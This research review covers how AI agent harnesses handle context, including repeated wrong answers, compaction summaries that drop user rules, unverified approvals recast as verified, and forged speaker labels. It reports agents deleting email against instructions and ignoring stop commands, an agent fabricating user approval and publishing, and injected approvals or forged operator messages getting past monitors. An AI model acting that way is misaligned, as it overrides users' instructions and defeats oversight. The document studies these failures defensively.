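
A single reminder was less dependable. Fifteen runs received one after their first counter error. Eight then kept the right count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. In some runs the model continued from its own wrong number despite the reminder.

The program that ran the experiment supplied the correct count. A harness could similarly supply values it can compute itself, such as the number of records processed, but not values that only the model has worked out. The test also used one small model and a counter that always goes up by one.

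### Repeating a wrong answer

In both of those tasks, every turn brought something new, whereas an agent that retries a failed task sees its old answers to the same problem. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Pigeonholing*, with 10 models and 10 kinds of task. They use "pigeonholing" to mean that a model's answers narrow around something already in its context. In their tests, a wrong answer appeared either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and nobody corrected it.

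Three large commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed worse when their context contained wrong answers, by an average of 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on programming problems. The researchers chose programming problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, so the 40% figure applies to hard cases.

Whether these models were influenced more by their own text or by the user's depended on the task. On programming problems, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered performance by 45%, and the model's own wrong replies lowered it by 36%. On 56 controversial claims, the models' own text had more influence. They abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, in 18% when the user expressed it, and in less than 5% when it was not in the context.

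Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell in these tests even though it reasoned before answering, so the protection that thinking gave Qwen3 on running totals does not extend to every task. This may be because a model can repeat an old answer when the question is the same, while an old total is rarely the right answer to a new turn.

Nam and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that performance fell further when the model's earlier turns contained more wrong answers. It fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. Copies of an outside document can also sway a model, but in this study the repeated claim appeared as the model's own.

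Seven small models answered graduate-level science questions with four options each, after seeing the same wrong answer planted in ten earlier turns. Between 75% and 99% of their incorrect choices matched the planted answer, compared with about a third if their mistakes had been spread evenly over the wrong options. The researchers had picked the planted answers at random, so these were not necessarily mistakes the models would have made anyway.

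The models' answers also varied less. After ten turns containing wrong answers, Gemma-2-9B gave practically the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts. A developer who runs an agent several times from the same context and takes the most common answer could therefore get near-perfect agreement on a mistake. A model's accuracy on a question beforehand poorly predicted its accuracy once the context contained wrong answers, so being good at a question offers little protection.

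As a remedy, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and planted wrong answers in the training prompts. Compared with the same training without the planted errors, this made accuracy 43% higher on average when the wrong answers in the test appeared as the model's own replies, and 60% higher when they came from the user. The benefit varied widely between models. With three wrong replies in context, Gemma-2-2B answered 4.0% of the graduate-level questions correctly after the ordinary training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and 33.8% after the new training. Qwen3-4B improved only from 16.2% to 17.7%.

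The training did not reliably help models correct their own failed attempts during a conversation. Learning to ignore a planted answer restores an ability the model already had, but a model that has failed on its own may be unable to solve the problem at all, and its failed attempts are also in the context.

### Taking the model's replies out

If old replies do this much harm, a harness could leave them out. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the user's next message with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full history.

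Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave results as good as the full history or better. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too, and each method used roughly an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the entire history lowered it substantially. Part of the explanation may be that 36.4% of users' later messages could stand on their own.

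Huang and colleagues also looked for cases where an old reply had damaged a new one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its old reply in view, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the old reply was removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 responses by GPT-5.2 for problems of this kind and flagged 104 of them (14.3%), spread across 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

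To test whether length alone caused the problem, the researchers took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96. This slightly overstates the effect of the replies' content, because some of the problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. But the result fits Sinha's finding that the content of old replies matters as well as their length.

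In most of these experiments, the model had not written the text presented as its own. Sinha and Nam planted the wrong answers, and the replies in Huang's conversations came from the original chat logs. A model has no record of what it wrote, so it can identify its own text only by the role label and the style. When Huang's team filled the history with unrelated text, one of GPT-5.2's responses included an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. An attacker who can write into the model's side of a conversation might therefore benefit from the same effect.

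Removing the model's earlier replies also partly restored accuracy on maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece. In such conversations, models tend to fill in missing details too early and then build on their guesses. Huang and colleagues also trained a small program to decide at each turn whether to keep the replies. For GPT-5.2, it preserved over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the text, a modest saving.

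These were chats, and an agent's old messages can contain information that a chatbot's do not, such as the only record in the context that the agent has already sent a payment. An agent that can't see this record might pay twice. A one-sentence summary would prevent the second payment only if it mentioned the first.

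## What do summaries leave out?

Leaving one old reply out of an agent's history can hide a payment. Compaction removes much more, because the harness replaces the whole history, including the user's instructions, with a summary that often fits on a page.

### How compaction works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history H. It starts compaction when the length ℓ(H) reaches a set share α of the context window L, that is, when ℓ(H) ≥ αL. With a window of 128,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, this happens at about 102,000 tokens.
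2. The harness sends the history to a model, often the one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary, C(H).
4. The harness discards H and puts C(H) in its place. Apart from any standing instructions that the harness adds again, the summary is now the agent's only account of the past.

Agent harnesses usually wait until the context window is 90% to 95% full before compacting it, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some drop old messages without summarising them. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) counted seven compaction strategies in 13 open-source coding agents.

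*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of the prompts used to request a summary. Anthropic's is an instruction to include anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps. The other, the Pi prompt, is a form for the model to fill in, with a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. Both produce short summaries. Histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the text that replaced them.

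A summary can easily omit a short rule such as "ask before deleting." The user may state it only once, in the first message, before hundreds of messages about the work itself. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without the rule, but it won't do the work correctly. Many other omissions are easier to repair. If the summary leaves out a file's contents, the agent can open the file again, but the rule may exist only in the discarded message.

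A missing rule also leaves no visible gap, because a context that has lost a rule looks the same as one that never had it. If the summary describes the job as clearing out old promotions, and the agent has a tool for deleting email, deleting is the obvious next step. (A summary can also turn a suggestion into an approval, but that is a different error.)

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described a case of this kind in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while the agent ran commands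 under comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when this happened. Neither Willison's post nor the paper by Wang and colleagues, which cites the incident as its motivation, contains independent confirmation, such as the summary itself. Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after several new messages telling it to stop.

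### A controlled test

Wang and colleagues set up a similar situation. Their agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and used the Pi prompt, as OpenClaw does. It had an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and a delete tool that needed no further approval. The user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

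The agent deleted email in 0 of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 after it. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the number fell to 13.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so the zero is based on 20 runs and the other figures are less precise than they look. The connection between the missing rule and the deletions is still fairly clear. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, even though the Pi prompt has a heading for it. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions that started from those five summaries, and in 28 of the other 75.

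An agent can break a rule that is in its context, as happened in the 13 sessions that went wrong despite the reminder. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How many rules survive

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and added them one at a time to the first user message of long histories. The histories came from chats, agents using tools, and research agents browsing the web. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each history's summary still stated the rule. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

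On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the figure varied enormously with the model, the prompt and the kind of history:

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

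GPT-5.4-mini's histories were longer, at about 220,000 tokens, so its lead is not a result of easier material. The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both lost practically every rule. Without them, the average would be about 23%. The chats were probably hardest partly because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 conversations, so the topic kept changing.

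Rules were also more likely to survive when they appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of rules survived in the tool-use histories when they were in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Retention was also higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Users have less control over whether a rule survives. Marking a rule as important raised its retention from 24% to 38% in one setting, and repeating it helped at first, but the gains stopped after about 30 repetitions.

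### From a lost rule to a broken one

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do once a rule is no longer in their context. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, worked on something else, and then got a request that the rule forbade. For example, it might be asked to email a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy allowed only internal recipients. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

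With the rule in the full history, none of the seven models broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Five of the models together broke the rule in none of the episodes where the summary kept it and 38% of those where the summary omitted it. Some of these episodes included text planted to make the summariser omit the rule, since attackers can also exploit this weakness.

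Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of cases, so losing a rule was not much better than never having had it. DeepSeek-V4 took the forbidden action more often after compaction (59%) than without any rule (37%). Chen attributes this to the summary making the pending task look normal while leaving out the objection to it. With only 27 episodes in each condition, though, the difference could be due to chance.

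Two further tests point to the summary as the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. It broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who tests an agent with one summarising model and then switches to a cheaper one could therefore cause more rule violations without changing the agent itself.

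Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules that a model would not follow without being told, such as a $100 spending limit. The increase was 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions could easily miss the problem.

Chen deliberately allowed the summaries few words. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure therefore describes aggressive compaction. The histories were also short, about 6,000 tokens in one of the tests, and a rule can lose much of its force in a longer history before any compaction takes place. In one of Wang's tests, an agent with tools had to respond to requests covered by six of the rules, and the researchers compared how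 often it complied:

| What the context contained | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

Wang and colleagues calculate the share of a rule's effect that remains after compaction as (c − n) / (u − n), where c is compliance after compaction, n is compliance without the rule, and u is compliance with the rule added after the summary. Here the result is (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or between 5% and 6%. Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect, but the long history had already weakened it.

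### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarising model to preserve every lasting rule. In the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, but both models still lost most of the rules.

Storing the rules separately improved results in both papers. Wang's team had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a list. At compaction, the harness added this list after the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, depending on the kind of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

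Chen's version, called constraint pinning, keeps the rules word for word and puts them back after every compaction. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule remained in the full history.

These results may be hard to match over a long session. Each of Chen's episodes ended with a single decision, but an agent working through an inbox has hundreds of chances to delete something, so even a small error rate can lead to a wrong deletion. This may be one reason 13 out of 100 sessions in the inbox test were still bad when the rule was repeated.

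Storing rules also doesn't ensure that the agent has the right ones. Wang's method reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a document. It adds new rules and skips duplicates, but the researchers describe no step for removing a rule that the user has withdrawn. Chen found a related problem with pinning. A forged operator message cancelling the pinned rule led to violations in 17% of cases. A label saying that the rule came from the operator is, like a role label, only more text to the model, and adding it lowered the rate only to 10%.

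### Why benchmark scores barely change

Although summaries lose so much, Salle and colleagues found little sign that agents that compact often do badly on long tasks. They tested agents on reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small models, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run on average.

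In one study, scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not measurably depend on the token threshold at which the agent's history was summarized. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries on a benchmark that involved reproducing papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. No alternative to ordinary summaries did better, even when the harness saved the complete history to a file that the agent could open. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus's score did not clearly change. The study used only a few tasks, with two runs in each setting, so it could have missed moderate effects.

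Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unusually forgiving. The goal never changes, no user interrupts with new instructions, and the agent can reread its progress from its own files on disk. The score mostly measures the finished work, so it may not fall when the agent loses a rule about how to do it.

The summaries did lose such rules, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The program-building task had three rules: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and the tenth omitted about two. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. These omissions don't explain why some agents cheated,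 because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Real users' instructions fared better than Wang's results would suggest. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, which contained 269 constraints that still applied when compaction took place. The next summary preserved 81% of them according to one judging model, and about 75% according to another. The gap between these figures and Wang's 17% has several possible causes:

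- More than a third of the users' constraints described features of the product, which are part of the task. Wang's rules were all separate from the task.
- The users' constraints arose from the work in hand. Wang's team had inserted most of its rules into conversations that took no notice of them.
- Salle's judge accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while Wang's required it to appear as an instruction.
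- The summarising models and harnesses were different.

Natural wording alone can't explain the gap. When Wang's team tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real software bug reports and requests, no method retained more than 28.6%. Neither paper separates the remaining causes.

The overall rate of 81% also doesn't show how much the losses varied by type of instruction. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The last two groups matter most for an inbox, since they cover instructions like "Don't delete anything yet."

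### When the summary is out of date

A summary can also keep a statement that is no longer true. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this. Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI, takes a description of the situation, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability without writing any text. This takes about 0.2 seconds, which makes Jev attractive for the many small decisions in an agent's loop.

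The researchers gave Jev logs of a person joining and leaving projects, mixed with entries about other people and followed by a one-line summary. They asked which projects the person now belonged to. When the summary was correct, Jev always answered correctly. When the summary omitted the last change, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases where it was an option, depending on the log, even though the log contradicted that answer. The share rose from 68% in 1,000-token logs to 93% in 20,000-token logs.

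Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, did much better when it wrote out its reasoning first. The table covers logs of up to 8,000 tokens, and its first results column is for people with two or more changes in the log.

| Model | Correct, no summary | Correct, outdated summary | Outdated summaries rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, immediate answer | 77% | 42% | 74% |
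| Qwen3.8-27B, written reasoning | 96% | 83% | 95% |

Even with reasoning, the model did better when asked whether the summary was right than when it had to notice the problem while answering another question. A harness would therefore benefit from checking summaries in a separate step.

Jev's confidence gave no useful warning of errors that followed an outdated summary. Yang and colleagues paired wrong answers with right ones at random and measured how often the wrong answer had lower confidence. The figure was 0.83 for mistakes Jev made on its own, but only 0.53 for those made after an outdated summary, barely better than chance. A harness that passes only low-confidence decisions to a stronger model would miss most of these errors.

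These were single decisions about artificial logs. They were easier in one important way than the decisions an agent faces after compaction, because the log was still in the context and a careful model could compare it with the summary. Compaction removes the log. An agent can reopen the inbox to see which emails are there, but it can't find out that the user told it to ask first unless the harness has kept that message.

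## How does an unverified approval come to look verified?

An agent may act without asking if it loses the instruction to ask first. It may also act too soon if its summary keeps a permission but omits the warning that nobody has verified the permission.

### A claim and its status

Suppose a planning agent passes on a refund request, and two other agents shorten the message in turn:

1. "The planner says this is authorised, not yet checked."
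2. "Authorised by the planner."
3. "Authorised."

All three versions contain the same claim that the refund is authorised. The claim's verification status is separate information, and it is already missing from the second version. That version also makes the planner seem to have granted the authorisation, when it originally reported one. The third version leaves out the planner, so a reader doesn't know whom to ask.

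Romanchuk and Bondar formalize this in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026). They write warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind a claim P and I is the set of valid inference rules that connect P to them. Warrant grows only if someone adds observations or validates stronger rules. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a claim gains a stronger warrant by passing through a tool, an interface or a model, without any justification for the change. In the refund example, O contains only the planner's report throughout, because rewording the message adds no observations. Looking up the refund in the payment system would add one.

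### What happens without the warning

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much a warning that an approval is unverified affects a monitor, a model that approves or refuses an agent's proposed actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that a monitor should approve only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, and 16 safe ones. Each request came in four versions: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim marked "UNVERIFIED" and attributed to the planner, with the claim alone, and with the claim marked "VERIFIED".

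Nine of the monitors were open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Hu had them choose between APPROVE and REFUSE without reasoning first, and calculated the probability of approval from the probabilities of the two words. These probabilities weren't available for the two commercially hosted models, so Hu took five answers with written reasoning and counted the approvals. The table shows average approval of the 40 risky requests for seven of the 11 monitors.

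| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

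The first five monitors approved far more often when the warning was missing, treating a bare claim almost like a verified one. Keeping the warning would not help with the last two. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the requests when nobody claimed authorisation and 99% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified. Even the "VERIFIED" mark was only a word in the note, so a monitor that relies on it depends on the honesty of whoever wrote the note.

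The warning also made monitors more cautious about safe requests. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of these with the bare claim and 40% with the marked one. This monitor became stricter in general, which doesn't mean it got better at telling risky requests from safe ones.

Removing the warning in this test also removed the planner's name, but a follow-up test separated the two. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky requests when the note recorded only that the requester had reported the authorisation, and 16% when the note included "UNVERIFIED". Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% and 5%, respectively. "Authorised by the planner" may therefore be nearly as misleading as "authorised".

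Hu also added such claims to requests from existing safety tests. Across nine open-weight models, a claim that a supervisor had authorised the request raised average approval of harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8% on WildGuard, and approval of unsafe tool calls from 53.0% to 73.5% on ATBench. Marking the claim as unverified reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

### How the warning disappears

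Hu tested whether ordinary agents lose the warning by themselves by having models shorten messages that contained it. In one test, the models summarised the message for another agent, and in the other, they compressed it into a memory note. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each result preserved the warning, weakened it (for example, by keeping only the source) or lost it.

| Model | Summaries that lost it, out of 12 | Memory notes that lost it | Memory notes that lost or weakened it |
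|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–7 | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 60% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 36% | 56% |

Of the 60 summaries, 10% to 13% lost the warning and 17% lost or weakened it. Most of the losses came from the smallest model. The memory notes, 50 from each of five models, were much worse. Llama-3.1-8B never lost the warning in a summary but lost it in 90% of its notes, so a developer can't judge a model's reliability from only one of these tasks.

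The results also depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, using a simpler set of labels, labeled 75% of the same summaries as having lost the warning. Two small open-weight models that judged the memory notes barely agreed with each other. The two stronger judges agreed on 93% of the notes, but no human labels confirm their verdicts.

Hu then joined the steps into a pipeline. A proposer made the request with its unverified claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B turned the summary into a memory note, and a monitor made the decision. The three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests before the message went through the pipeline and 57% to 81% afterwards. They also stopped refusing safe requests, which they had previously rejected 47% to 100% of the time.

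Loss of the warning explains only part of this increase, because the pipeline also changed the length and tone of the messages. Of the notes on risky requests, 15 had lost the warning, and 11 of those had also lost the claim of authorisation. Average approval of the 15 notes was still between 68% and 85%, depending on the monitor, so the monitors must have approved many notes that didn't mention authorisation.

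### Trying to keep the warning in the text

None of Hu's remedies worked reliably:

- **A better summariser.** With Llama-3.1-8B in this role, the wording of the warning survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval of risky requests fell only from 58% to 48% for one monitor and from 53% to 43% for another. The summaries tended to state the authorisation as a fact and leave the caveat for a separate sentence at the end.
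- **An instruction to summarise faithfully.** This removed the effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only part of it for the Qwen models.
- **Putting the warning back into the final note.** On the 15 notes that had lost it, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained high. The warning seemed to work better beside the claim than at the end, although Hu could compare the two positions on only four notes.
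- **An instruction to the monitor to accept only verified authorisation.** This removed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests that did have verified authorisation.
- **A separate data field for the status.** When the status was in a JSON field, a labelled slot in structured text, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in about 85% of summaries, up from 20% to 25% with ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in every prose summary and in only 10% of those made from JSON.

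The JSON field failed because it was still part of the text that the model rewrote. Hu recommends that the harness store the status outside the text, attached to the particular claim, and that the monitor read it from there. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a similar separation of evidence from claims in long-term memory. Hu did not build such a system, so the experiments give better evidence that text-based remedies are weak than that the alternative works. Small models wrote all the summaries and notes, and the experiments used only 56 handwritten requests.

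### Stronger models and invented tasks

Stronger models make related mistakes when they summarise. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on summarising the histories of tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs. When the agent continued from the summaries, it completed only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Some summaries left out information, and the agent repeated work until it ran out of allowed actions. Others presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent tended to stop too early. The task was hard because the summaries had to be about a tenth of the length of the history. The overall scores do not separate the two kinds of error.

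In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent searching for a person had partially verified one candidate, Tom, before compaction. Afterwards it moved on to another candidate and never finished checking Tom, which led to an error.

The summariser can also add claims of its own. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. They then had GPT-5.6 Luna write 667 summaries using OpenClaw's prompt, and checked whether each entry had a source in a tool result or the previous summary. Such a source was missing for only 3.4% of exact identifiers, but for 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of requests listed as still pending from the user.

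These percentages overstate how much the model invented. The check did not count the user's original request as a source, so an entry that correctly restated it could fail. The researchers also describe the figures as upper bounds because Jev, the decision model that did the checking, tended to reject too many entries.

Some of the invented entries misled the agent. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed sending the film list as a to-do, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. Tool results supported only four of those 29 entries. Successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, so this count doesn't prove that the entries caused the failures. Better evidence is that deleting the entries without a source raised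 the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%. The harness had to delete such entries after every compaction because the model kept writing new ones.

### Words credited to the wrong speaker

An approval can also look genuine because the agent mistakes its own message for the user's. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, describes Claude Code doing this. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, he recounts asking for a local preview of an article and a list of its five worst errors. The agent found the errors, wrote itself a message saying that they were intentional and that it should deploy the article, and then published it. When Dwyer questioned this, it insisted that he had written the instruction, although the conversation was still in its context.

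Compaction can make such a mix-up harder to correct because it removes the original messages. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, traces one cause to how coding agents prepare their histories for the summariser. A harness normally stores each message's role in a separate field, but some harnesses join all the messages into one text before compaction, with a written label, such as "User", before each. If a document the agent has read contains text that looks like one of these labels, the summariser may attribute the document's words to the user.

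Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, tested nine harnesses by putting the same false approval into a tool result and compacting the history. Each harness had 15 trials, five with each of three models. In the five harnesses that flatten the history, the summary recorded the approval as the user's in 87% to 100% of trials:

- pi, opencode and Aider: 15 of 15
- OpenHands: 14 of 15
- Cline: 13 of 15

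This never happened in the four coding agents that keep roles in separate fields (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue). Their summaries often mentioned the approval but treated it as something in a document. With no failures in 60 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. A model may also ignore the role fields, since Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role marks when models identify a speaker.

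Two further results suggest that the label is the main cause. In earlier tests with pi, the same text was credited to the user in 87% of cases when it carried a false label and 6% when it had no label. The overall rate also varied little between summarising models from three companies, from 67% to 69%.

### When agents act on a false approval

A false approval does less harm if the agent doesn't act on it. Dabirsiaghi gave the summaries to agents that could run commands and checked whether they ran the one that had supposedly been approved. The command was harmless, and the test harness had no permission prompt or other safeguard to block it.

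With pi, agents ran the command in all five trials after sessions of about 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five after sessions of about 112,000 or 263,000 tokens. With three of the other flattening harnesses, they ran it in one of five long sessions. But with OpenHands they ran it in four of five, probably because OpenHands shortens each event and so gives the summariser much less text. Without the false approval, agents never ran the command in these tests.

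In the longer sessions, agents ran the command in only two of five trials, whether the approval was false or came from a real user message, so they were not telling the two apart. They probably ran it so rarely because the approval was less prominent in summaries of longer histories, which makes agents more cautious about real and false permissions alike.

Dabirsiaghi also ran pi as a complete program, with a scripted user. The agent first refused to run the command, but ran it after compaction in three of six sessions with the false approval. It never ran the command in five comparison sessions without the false approval. This count leaves out a sixth comparison session, in which the agent ran the command before compaction. These numbers are too small to settle much. Even if the false approval had no effect, all three cases would come from the six sessions that included it about 12% of the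 time.

Whether the agent acted depended partly on whether its earlier refusal survived in the summary. The refusal survived about half the time, and the agent then continued to refuse. In a separate test, the history contained a detailed account of why the command was unsafe, and agents ran the command in only one of 40 trials with planted text. That account was unusually thorough, and real agents don't always inspect a command so carefully.

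Agents also refused a plainly harmful command every time, even when the summary recorded an approval. All the agents that acted on a false approval used OpenAI models, so the rates may not apply to other companies' models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the test history in 10 of 18 attempts, which stopped the experiment before an agent could act.

### Repairing the record of who said what

The most direct fix is to keep roles in separate fields during compaction, as four of the harnesses already do. A harness that flattens its history can escape the labels, which means altering label-like text inside a document so that the summariser can't mistake it for a real label. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce the error rate to that of unlabelled text. That rate was 6% in pi, but it reached 28% when he flattened a history and used Gemini CLI's prompt without its rule against injected instructions.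 The rule was much less effective than separate roles. Across falsely labelled and unlabelled text combined, adding it to a flattened history lowered the error rate from 53% to 46% for Anthropic's model and from 83% to 62% for OpenAI's.

A second repair checks the summary after the model has written it. The harness still has the user's real messages, so a program can compare them with every claim that the summary attributes to the user. Requiring an exact match rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. Dabirsiaghi's program instead tests whether a claim resembles text from an untrusted source more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the harness removes the attribution to the user but keeps the claim.

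| Threshold | Legitimate claims demoted | False attributions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 82% |

Dabirsiaghi recommends the threshold of 0.15. The 2% figure is based on 324 claims from only four sessions, so it could be quite different in ordinary use. Nobody has tested the check against an attacker who knows how it works, and Dabirsiaghi expects such an attacker could often evade it.

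The check also wouldn't catch the refund message that was shortened to "Authorised", because that message doesn't name the user as its source. Anthropic describes an approval system that doesn't rely on such messages. Before an agent acts, a separate model examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user approved something can't influence its decision. This protection depends on the harness keeping the user's original messages, because a summary written by the agent's model could reintroduce the claim.

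## How strongly do worked examples steer a decision?

An accurately reported past approval can still influence a new decision if it appears in a few-shot example. The approval applies only to the old case, and the written policy should settle the new one. But in a recent experiment on refund and claim requests, changing the recorded decisions on three past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate for the new request by about 30 to 55 percentage points.

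### What an example can teach

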